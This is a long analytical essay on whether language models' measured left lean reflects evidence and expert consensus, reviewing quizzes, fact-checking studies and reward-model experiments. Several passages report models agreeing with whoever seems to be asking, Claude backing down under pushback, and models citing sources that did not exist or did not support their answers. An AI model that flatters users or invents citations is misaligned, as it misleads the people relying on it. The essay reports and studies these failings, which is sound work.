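# Does the left lean of language models reflect evidence and expertise?

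## The argument and its premises

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When researchers put political questions to these models and place the answers on a left–right scale, most models come out left of centre. Many conservatives regard that as a defect. A common defence is that the models' answers merely reflect what evidence and experts support, and that the left happens to agree with the experts more often than the right does. Its slogan comes from a joke by the American comedian Stephen Colbert: "reality has a well-known liberal bias" ("liberal" in the American sense of left of centre).

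A model's *lean* is the direction in which its answers fall on a left–right scale, whether or not that is a fault. *Bias* is a lean that the evidence does not justify, or one-sidedness on a question that evidence does not decide. Defenders of the models accept that they lean left but deny that this is bias. Whether the defenders are right depends a good deal on whether a question is empirical or about values. An *empirical question*, such as whether vaccines cause autism, is one that facts could in principle settle. Many empirical questions have an *expert consensus*, an answer that a large majority of qualified specialists in the field accept. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree on a *value question*, such as whether the state may execute murderers.

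### Measuring lean

Researchers most often measure a model's political lean with a quiz written for people. The Political Compass Test, online since 2001, has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two scores, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). Researchers may have to press a chatbot to answer. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, opened a new chat for every question, told the chatbot to choose one of the options, repeated the instruction up to five times if it refused, and scored the most frequent of three answers.

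They tested seven chatbots this way in late 2025. The mainstream ones, when they answered at all, mostly scored on the left. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved right on the Compass since an earlier round of testing, but a shorter quiz from the Pew Research Center placed it among the "establishment liberals". Truth Search, from Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets but still scored as liberal on both quizzes.

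Other tests have had similar results. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists several, including David Rozado's 2024 study, in which most of 24 models gave left-of-centre answers across eleven questionnaires. Antipov (2026) reports in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* that fifteen of sixteen leading models landed on the left-libertarian side of a political test in July 2026, even after the testers had shuffled and reworded the questions.

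The scores are less reliable than their precise coordinates suggest. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Compass to eight open models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other settings. Most of the models still averaged out as left-libertarian, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the result. The team also recovered the test's unpublished formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website, and pointed out that random guessing averages out at the exact centre. A small model that scores near zero may therefore have no discernible politics. "Left of centre" on this test means left of the point the quiz's writers chose as the centre, which does not mark the average voter of any country.

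The measured lean also depends on the questions asked. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, with the same models' votes on actual Swiss referendums. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with parties on the left and steadily less with parties further right. They sided most with two centre parties, Die Mitte and the FDP, on the referendums. Two of the models voted No on 83 to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks more like caution than ideology.

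Another approach is to have judges rate the slant of a model's ordinary answers rather than test its "opinions". The judges can be members of the public, as in a large study from Stanford and Dartmouth, or other models. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 ChatGPT users put election questions to their own accounts just before the November midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. Two models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but detectable amount. Any lean in the judges should largely cancel out of this comparison, but it would still affect an estimate of where ChatGPT stands overall.

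Researchers can also count one-sided responses. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests models with pairs of opposed requests, such as arguing that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then arguing that it weakens it. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* explains that the test checks whether both requests get equally detailed and engaged replies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 (Fortune, 2025). By October 2026 it was reporting 99% for its newest models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). A high score shows that a model will argue either side on request, but the model may still lean when someone asks it a question directly.

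The language models tested in autumn 2026 did not all lean left. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in October, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. In the main sample of 479 races, GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers that named a major-party candidate, while Grok chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (林, *AI也有政黨傾向？*, 2026). Each model also refused more than 300 times, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the same question. OpenAI objected that answers from the developer interface do not show what people see in ChatGPT. Requests for voting advice are also rare, at about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Preparing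 for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Still, both models could search the same web and gave opposite recommendations, so if evidence settled how to vote, at least one of them was misreading it badly.

Swedish researchers who gave models writing tasks instead of asking for a verdict found less of a lean. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 political issues. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, which may differ from the American middle, while Grok departed from the rest on migration, crime and gender. The left lean is thus fairly consistent in answers to short, general political statements, but it weakens, and sometimes disappears, when the task is more concrete.

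### From a joke to an argument

Colbert made the joke on 29 April 2006 at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, speaking in what wist.info (2023) calls his "faux conservative persona". The character was explaining away President George W. Bush's 32% approval rating. In the Democracy Now! transcript, he says that polls merely reflect what people are thinking in "reality", and that reality has a well-known liberal bias. The "reality" in the original joke was therefore an opinion poll, with no reference to experts.

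In July 2025 the economist Paul Krugman applied the line to language models in *The Road to MechaHitler*. Grok had just produced a run of antisemitic posts after Musk tried to make it less "politically correct", and Vice President JD Vance had seen some truth in the idea that AI is a left-leaning technology. To find out why anyone would think so, Krugman asked Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves, and read the AI summaries. The answers were that climate change is real and caused mainly by human activity, and that tax cuts rarely, if ever, pay for themselves. Both answers agree with what most specialists say and contradict positions that Krugman attributes to the Republican party. He concluded that the party had moved away from informed opinion while the models had stayed with it, so that "the fault lies not in the models but in the movement".

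Krugman concedes in the post that language models "don't reveal reality", but says that on subjects like climate and economic policy they usually do a good job of summarising expert, informed views about reality. This claim is much easier to defend than the slogan, but it differs from it by making the argument only as good as the experts. His evidence is also thin, because he picked two empirical questions on which expert opinion is lopsided and did not ask how often the tests that find a left lean use such questions.

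The philosopher Dan Williams gave a reason to expect models to follow experts, which Krugman had not done. His essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" appeared on 3 March 2026, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*. In a passage that Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, he argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, whereas language models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back. By the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's account, he argues that social media companies profit from attention, which rewards division, while AI companies compete to sell the most intelligent and accurate system, which pushes them towards evidence. He adds that a chatbot can address a person's particular doubts with encyclopaedic knowledge, and that it answers any number of follow-up questions without condescending.

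The commercial argument is strongest where customers can notice errors. A programmer notices when a model's code fails and will switch to another model. But hardly any customer would notice that a model had misjudged the effects of a minimum wage, so commercial pressure for accuracy is probably weakest on the questions that divide left from right. Williams himself expects an effect only "at the margin", and he thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the information people get. Hvylya notes that Williams also calls the thesis highly speculative and grants that expert opinion is often biased and wrong. Williams's scale runs from populist to expert, which matches right and left only where populists are mostly on the right.

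### Three versions of the claim

People who repeat Colbert's line can mean different things by it. In the *factual version*, the left is right about the facts, so an accurate machine will agree with it. This is the boldest reading and the hardest to use, because it requires a way to establish the facts without relying on experts. It also treats the left's positions as if they were all right or all wrong together, when a party can be right about the climate and wrong about housing.

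Krugman retreats to the *consensus version* of the argument, which holds that models report expert consensus and that this consensus matches left positions more often than right ones. One could check both claims by listing questions, finding out what specialists think, and comparing their views with the models' answers and with left and right positions.

In the *inheritance version* of the argument, models sound like the educated people who wrote their training text. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* makes this case. It lists Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and the PLOS scientific journals among the largest sources behind two well-known models, and describes newspapers and academic publishers as heavily overrepresented compared with their share of the internet. According to the article, when a chatbot errs, it errs towards the mainstream. The article also acknowledges that a technology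 can give people a shared picture of reality that isn't true. Brookings attributes the lean to Reddit and Wikipedia, which are less scholarly sources.

That admission is the weak point of inheritance as a defence. Inheritance may explain the lean, but a model would reproduce educated writers' shared mistakes as fluently as their correct views. A model trained on the respectable English prose of 1910 would probably have produced favourable text about eugenics, which many educated people then supported. Knowing that a view came from educated people therefore neither establishes nor refutes it. If those writers formed their opinions by following evidence, the model's views have the same support, and the inheritance argument becomes the consensus version. But this claim about the writers needs separate support, which no inventory of training data can provide.

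Inheritance may not be the whole explanation, because training has more than one stage. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant using examples, ratings and written rules, and often a *reward model*, whose scores for answers guide the process. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which base models started out further right and moved left with later training. Its own experiments found a left lean in reward models, including ones trained on data meant to capture only truth. If that is the pattern, some of the lean comes from post-training, and Thilo Hagendorff argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) that the usual goals of post-training themselves correlate with left-leaning principles. However, it is uncertain where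 base models start out politically. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports a finding that questionnaires do not work on base models at all, because the answers vary too much with the phrasing.

### What the defence needs

For the lean to be no bias, the consensus version has to be true and has to account for what the tests pick up. That takes four premises:

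1. Where experts agree, their answer more often matches the left's.
2. Models give that answer because it is well supported.
3. Such questions make up much of what lean tests measure.
4. Expert agreement reflects evidence and not shared politics.

Supporting the "more often" in premise 1 requires a count over a fair sample of questions. Climate and tax cuts are only two cases, and a conservative could no doubt find two that point the other way.

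Premise 2 is about how a model arrives at its answer. A model that gives the experts' answer because it flatters the person asking agrees with the experts only by luck. One way to test for this is to change something irrelevant to the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models and concluded that questionnaire scores partly reflect sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever seems to be asking. The Princeton result on memory, though small, points in the same direction. These findings show that evidence is not the only influence on models' answers, but they don't show that models ignore it.

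Premise 3 connects the argument to the measured lean, but Krugman's post does not address it. One proposition on the Political Compass Test reads "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral". A model's answer to it affects the model's score, as do its answers to all but one of the 62 propositions, according to Debevc and colleagues. Yet no body of specialists has a finding on it. If most of the lean comes from items like this, the argument would leave most of the lean unexplained even if the models were entirely right about the climate.

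Krugman shifted the claim from reality to the experts, which makes the argument depend on the last premise. Specialists may agree because the data support only one conclusion. They may also agree partly because people of similar politics entered the field, chose its questions and reviewed one another's papers. The two kinds of agreement can be hard to tell apart from outside the field, or from the published text that a model learns from.

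## Questions with an expert answer

### Where the experts side

Human-caused climate change is the strongest case for the claim that experts side with the left. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) examined a random sample of 3,000 climate papers and found four that doubted it. In a survey by Myers and colleagues from the same year, 91% of 2,780 Earth scientists attributed global warming mostly to human activity, as did 98.7% of the 153 confirmed climate specialists among them. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents agreed with the scientists, compared with 27% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents.

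Vaccine safety is a similar case. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded in 2011 that the evidence favours rejecting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and a 2019 Danish study of 657,461 children found no link. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 31% of Republicans but only 5% of Democrats thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent. "Follow the experts" can be ambiguous even here. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim. A model that deferred to government websites rather than to specialists would have changed its answer that month.

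Rent control is the clearest case of experts disagreeing with the left. When the University of Chicago polled a panel of leading economists in 2012, 81% disagreed that rent limits in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the supply and quality of affordable housing, and 2% agreed. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) found that San Francisco landlords newly subject to rent control reduced the rental housing they supplied by 15%, which raised rents across the city by about 5%, although rent control did benefit the tenants it protected. Rent limits are still popular on the left, and Zohran Mamdani won New York's 2025 mayoral election on a promise to freeze rents.

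Nuclear power and genetically modified food are weaker examples of the left disagreeing with experts than people often suppose. In Pew's 2014 survey of American scientists, 65% favoured building more nuclear plants, compared with 45% of the public. That is a majority but not a consensus, and the decision depends on cost as well as safety. In Pew's 2025 survey, 69% of Republicans were in favour, but so were 52% of Democrats. Scientists agree much more about modified food, which 88% thought safe to eat in the 2014 survey, compared with 37% of the public. But distrust of it in the United States is not partisan. In 2016, 40% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans told Pew that it was worse for health than other food. In Europe the opposition has come more clearly from the left, especially from Green parties.

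Economists' view of tariffs has stayed the same while the parties' views on trade have changed. No member of the Chicago panel agreed in 2018 that new steel and aluminium tariffs would make Americans better off. When the House of Representatives approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, 132 Republicans voted for it and most Democrats voted against it. By 2017, 67% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans told Pew that free trade agreements were good for the country. A model that had given the economists' answer throughout would have seemed closer to the Republicans in 1993 and to the Democrats in 2017.

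Six hand-picked questions can help test whether a model follows evidence, because a model that does should agree with the left on vaccines and disagree with much of the left on rent control. They cannot establish that experts agree with the left more often than with the right.

### Could one side be right about everything?

In *What are the chances you're right about everything?* (2020), the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi gives a reason to be suspicious of anyone who sides with one party on every issue. American political opinions come in bundles. A person's view on gun control predicts their views on abortion and climate policy, even though the answer to one has little logical bearing on the others. A partisan who accepts the whole bundle has to believe that their own side is reliable on all of these questions and, because the two sides give opposite answers, that the other side does worse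 than a coin toss. Joshi finds it hard to think of a plausible psychological reason why half the population would be reliably wrong about so many separate things.

A political side's answers to different questions are not independent, because a single habit can produce many correct answers. If they were independent coin tosses, a given side would get ten yes-or-no questions all right about once in a thousand tries. But suppose one side takes its facts from specialists who are right nine times in ten, and the other side rejects whatever the specialists conclude. The first side should then expect to get nine answers out of ten right, and the other side one. Something like this may be happening in the United States, where 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told Pew in 2024 that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists.

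The reply works only where the left defers to specialists, and much of the left does not do so on rent control. It also doesn't cover value questions, which have no specialists to defer to. Krugman's defence of the models has the same limits. A model that leans left because it follows experts should stop leaning left where experts disagree with the left. If it still leans left there, it has probably picked up the whole bundle of left-wing views from its training.

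### Falsehoods from each side

In 2026 Just Facts, an American research group, ran a similar test, which its president, James Agresti, describes in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). The group put 100 multiple-choice questions to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. Each question was aimed at a falsehood popular on one side of politics. One asks whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as Donald Trump has said. It ranked fifth of 36 developed countries in 2020. Another asks whether government funding per college student has risen or fallen since 2000. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have said it fell, but by Agresti's figures it rose 31% after inflation once federal money is included.

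ChatGPT correctly answered 94% of the questions aimed at the right's falsehoods and 75% of those aimed at the left's. Gemini scored 91% and 76%, and Claude 91% and 81%. Grok did better on the questions aimed at the left's falsehoods, scoring 73% and 84%. Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The published percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers are consistent only with 67 questions aimed at the left's falsehoods and 33 at the right's. Grok's 73% therefore means 24 correct answers out of 33, and two or three more correct answers would have removed most of its gap.

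Just Facts sensibly fixed its analysis plan before opening any accounts, and it used new accounts in a fresh browser so that the chatbots could not tailor their answers to a user's history. But the same group chose the falsehoods, wrote the questions and decided the answers, and Issues & Insights mentions no check that the two sets of questions were equally hard. Some of the questions about the left depend on a fine distinction between measures. One asks what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The answer is under 1%, but the better-known official figures on food insecurity are many times higher because they cover a whole year and a wider range of hardship. A model that confused the two measures would get the question wrong even if it had no political leaning.

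Unequal difficulty cannot explain everything, because Grok did better on the questions about the left. A larger test showed the same split between models. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions about the news to the same four models. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini aligned with the left, while Grok's mostly favoured the right. Errors caused by confusion rather than bias should favour each side about equally, so if this pattern is real, it counts against premise 2.

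The Just Facts study also suggests that the models' correct answers often came from something other than the evidence they cited. The models got about 81% of the questions right, but only 46% of the sources they cited existed and supported the answer. Some of the correct answers may have come from Just Facts itself, since many of the questions were already on its website and both Grok and Claude cited the site.

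Claude also backed down under pressure in a follow-up exchange about deaths in the Covid vaccine trials. It had written that the death rate was slightly higher in the vaccine groups, but that later real-world evidence reversed this. Just Facts objected that randomised trials are better evidence, and Claude agreed and blamed its deference to "institutional consensus". Agresti treats this as an admission of error, but it could just as well be sycophancy. About 0.1% of people died in each arm of the trials, too few to reveal much about mortality either way, so the objection didn't settle the matter and Claude's original appeal to later evidence was at least partly reasonable.

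### Training on truth alone

If following the evidence leads left, then training a model only to tell true statements from false ones should make it lean left. Suyash Fulay and colleagues at MIT tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They started from three base models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They turned these into reward models using four sets of true and false statements: facts about people and things from Wikipedia, school science questions, questions designed to attract common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by other models. They trained each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset five times, on different portions of the data.

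The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually showed a larger gap.

One possible explanation is that the "truth" data contained politics. The team searched it for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. They found political content in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Another possible explanation is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a model could learn to give both lower scores. To test this, the team trained a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean on the dataset that other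 models had written, so style may explain the lean in the three combinations that used that dataset. On the other three datasets, its results were not clearly related to those of the full models.

This control is incomplete because the simple model was trained only on the truth data, whereas the base models had already been trained on a large amount of web text. They could have learned from that text that accurate writing and left-leaning writing tend to sound alike, in ways that three-word sequences would not capture. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

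The breakdown by topic makes the climate explanation unlikely. The regression gives a baseline preference of 0.050 reward points for left-leaning statements, plus an adjustment for each topic, and the table shows the sum of the two. The ordinary reward models in the right-hand column learned from human ratings of answers and use a different scale, so only the order of topics is comparable between columns.

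| Topic | Left preference, truth-trained models | Left preference, ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | 0.232 | 0.669 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.124 | 0.538 |
| Renewable energy | 0.111 | 0.860 |
| Immigration | 0.101 | 0.349 |
| Climate change | 0.066 | 1.371 |
| Minimum wage | 0.014 | 0.599 |
| Healthcare | −0.017 | 0.544 |
| Taxation | −0.031 | −0.125 |
| Death penalty | −0.151 | 0.483 |

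*A negative number means that right-leaning statements scored higher.*

The truth-trained models' left preference on climate change was barely above the baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their left preference on labour unions was more than three times as large. On the death penalty they preferred the right-leaning statements by a wide margin, even though that is a value question. This pattern looks more like associations from earlier training than a response to evidence. The climate result is weak partly because the team had removed the climate questions from the training data, so those questions cannot have produced the lean. The ordinary reward models, which learned from what people liked, did show a large left preference on climate.

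### Arguing for the right and checking its posts

Other researchers have looked for the asymmetry in political claims themselves. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots try to persuade voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people each had a short conversation with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the models to be fact-based. A model from Perplexity, an AI search company, then scored the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100.

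Messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on accuracy, on average, than messages for Harris. Messages for the right-wing candidates also scored lower in the other two countries, but under the standard instructions the gap was only about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland. In a further experiment, messages for and against a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics did not differ significantly in accuracy. If the right's positions were generally harder to defend truthfully, the Canadian gap should have been much bigger, so most of the American result is probably specific to Trump.

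The American gap also appeared in all twelve other models that Lin and colleagues tested, including Grok 2. When these models wrote opening replies to 400 of the participants, the pro-Trump replies scored 49 points lower on average. The gap narrowed as conversations went on, falling in the team's statistical model from about 35 points in the opening message to under 10 in the last. This was mostly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate, so the models could produce accurate arguments for Trump but did not start with them.

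That suggests one explanation besides the facts being against Trump: the training text may contain more careful writing in favour of Harris. A model told to argue for each candidate would then produce better-sourced arguments for her, and the score would partly measure what each candidate's supporters had written. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who refereed the paper, wrote in an accompanying article that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'" (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

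Fact-checks of real posts avoid this problem, because people wrote the claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 requests that users of the social network X made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, asking whether a post was true. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. But users chose the posts, so they were not a random sample, and users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. If people ask mostly about claims that look doubtful, the result describes only the doubtful-looking posts from each party.

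Grok's verdicts are the most interesting because Elon Musk has tried to move it right and the users who asked it for fact-checks were mostly Republicans. If a right-leaning model still rated the right's posts as less accurate, that would strongly support the view that language models' left lean reflects evidence and expertise. But Grok's results on the Brookings quizzes were mixed, so it did not clearly lean right in 2025. The two bots also gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

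### Who checks the checker?

Both studies used a language model to rate accuracy, even though the lean of language models is what is in dispute. Perplexity's model was also not independent of the American experiment, because Perplexity was part of the system that produced the arguments. David Rand is an author of both papers, so they are not wholly separate confirmations.

Before publication, a referee raised a related problem, asking whether the claim that Trump managed the pandemic effectively is a checkable fact or an opinion, according to the peer-review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the manuscript's earlier title). The researchers replied with examples of claims that they thought rested on checkable facts. In one, the chatbot had argued that tax reform and job creation under Trump led to strong growth and showed his competence. Perplexity's model marked this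 down for selecting facts one-sidedly and ignoring that the growth continued a trend from the Obama years. In another, it marked down a claim that Harris had been unwavering on policy, because she had changed several positions.

The Harris example is a fairly ordinary factual correction. The Trump example is a dispute about what caused economic growth and a complaint that a text written to persuade was one-sided. Other examples in Lin and colleagues' supplement are no clearer. A passage suggesting that Trump might take a more nuanced line on climate in future scored 20, although it was a prediction. A passage that called Harris a "compelling choice" for people who want honest leadership scored 100. The accuracy score therefore included judgements about emphasis and interpretation, so "more false claims" is too strong a description of the 22.5-point gap. These examples are too few to show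 that the judge favoured Harris overall.

To check the judge, the team had a newer Perplexity model rate 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had already rated. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average, which is easier to match than one person's scores, and at 0.69 with individual fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at 0.62. This is good evidence that the model judges much as fact-checkers do, but if fact-checkers lean politically, the model would reproduce that lean.

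The other check was meant to address that possibility. The team showed 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans 80 of the chatbots' statements with Perplexity's verdicts, and asked how far they agreed with the verdicts. On average, they agreed with each of the 80 verdicts, and the researchers took this to rule out bias in the judge as the explanation. But the average agreement was 4.37 on a six-point scale where 3.5 is neutral, and people who have just read a confident verdict are likely to move towards it. The check would have been more convincing if the same people had scored the statements without seeing the verdicts.

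Comparing models with professional fact-checkers is more circular when the models can search the web, since they may agree simply because they have read the fact-checkers' work. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots with web access, when tested as fact-checkers, cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact more than any other source. NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, rated nearly 99% of the sources they cited as credible, but the mix skewed left. Still, Renault and colleagues found only moderate agreement between chatbots and human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok matched the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time.

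Just Facts tried to avoid the problem by asking questions with statistical answers, which take little judgement to grade. But choosing the questions still takes judgement, and a partisan group can influence the result through that choice as much as a partisan grader could. A better test would have people from both sides write the questions and agree on the answers before any model is tested. It would also include enough cases like rent control to show whether the models ever reject the left's position when the experts do.

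## Questions of value

Premise 3 is that questions with an expert answer make up much of the content of tests of political lean. The largest study of how Americans see the models' politics mostly used questions that have no expert answer, and it still found a left lean.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed people pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked which way each answer slanted. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies,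 and Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gave two reasons for rejecting the defence that people were mistaking facts for politics. Their topics, which included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, mostly involve trade-offs that facts cannot resolve. Also, Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many of these topics.

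The first reason is the stronger one. A Democrat who reads that humans are warming the planet may rate the statement as left-leaning because it sounds like something Democrats say, and still fully believe it. So when both parties agree that an answer is slanted, this shows that the slant is easy to see, but not that it is unjustified. Hall grants that an answer can be correct without seeming neutral. When OpenAI responded to the study, the three researchers told Fox Business that the models look left-slanted to users "whatever the underlying reasons or motivations" (*AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

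They also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance", and people found them less slanted and rated them higher for quality. The same instruction would make an answer about whether vaccines cause autism worse. Here readers preferred the neutral answers, as one would expect if the original answers had been taking sides on values, though readers' ratings of quality don't measure accuracy.

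### What evidence can settle about the death penalty

Hall's example of a value question is whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered in favour of abolition, on the grounds that execution allows no second chance and that abolition "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. Google's model gave strong arguments for both sides, and readers scored its answer as neutral.

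The question of whether to have the death penalty does have empirical parts. Researchers can study whether executions prevent murders that life imprisonment would not, and how the cost of a capital trial and its appeals compares with the cost of decades in prison. They can also study how often courts sentence innocent people to death, and how often anyone discovers the mistake in time. None of these is easy to study. Places with and without the death penalty differ in much besides their laws, and counts of wrongful convictions leave out those that nobody discovers.

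Suppose, though, that researchers had settled all three and found (the numbers are invented) that each execution prevents one murder, that one in fifty of the people executed is innocent, and that an execution costs twice as much as life imprisonment. Fifty executions would prevent fifty murders and kill 49 murderers and one innocent person. Someone who wants to save as many innocent lives as possible would probably support them. Someone who thinks the state must never kill a prisoner would oppose them whatever the numbers. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die would support executions even if they deterred nobody. New findings on deterrence could change the first person's mind but not the other two's.

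Criminologists could therefore supply every number without settling the question. If a model gives only arguments for abolition, its answer cannot be a summary of their findings. The left-leaning answer doesn't seem to come from training on truth either, since the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truthfulness preferred right-leaning statements on this topic.

### A worked example

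An invented test can illustrate how much of a model's lean expert agreement could explain. The test has 40 items, each with a left-wing answer and a right-wing answer. Eight items are empirical, and experts agree with the left on all of them. The other 32 are value questions. The model gives the experts' answer to every empirical item and the left-wing answer to 24 of the value questions.

| Items | Number | Left answers | Left answers in an even split | Extra left answers |
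|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Value | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| All | 40 | 32 | 20 | 12 |

The model gives 12 more left answers than an even split would. Agreement with experts accounts for 4 of them, a third of the lean, even though the model gets every fact right and the experts side with the left every time. The value items account for the other 8 because there are four times as many of them, although the model's answers lean further left on the empirical items.

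If the model had split the value items evenly, it would still have given 24 left answers out of 40, and defenders would be right that this smaller lean was not bias. The even split is only a baseline for the arithmetic, since there is no reason to think that each side is right about half of the value items.

The result depends heavily on the mix of empirical and value items. With twice as many empirical items, expert agreement could explain most of the lean. Applying the defence to a real test therefore requires sorting the test's items first.

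### The *Washington Post* test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put 30 political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were left-only and one was right-only. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each argued for higher taxes on the rich, against the death penalty, or both, and evidence alone could not establish either position.

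The Decoder objects that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a balanced answer would play down facts or rights. The objection about science repeats the consensus version of the defence, but a belief in human rights is a value, however widely people share it.

A more damaging criticism is that the instructions encouraged one-sided answers. The *Post* told the chatbots to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old, and not to give "the essay" a title. Thirty words leave little room for a second side, and essays often argue for one side. An independent critic reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing these constraints in stages. In the last stage, the critic also dropped fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, and kept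 a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the *Post*'s instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No fringe questions either | 15.8% | 0% |

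Most of GPT-5.5's drop came from changing the instructions, before the critic removed any questions. The *Post*'s headline figure is therefore weak evidence of how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use.

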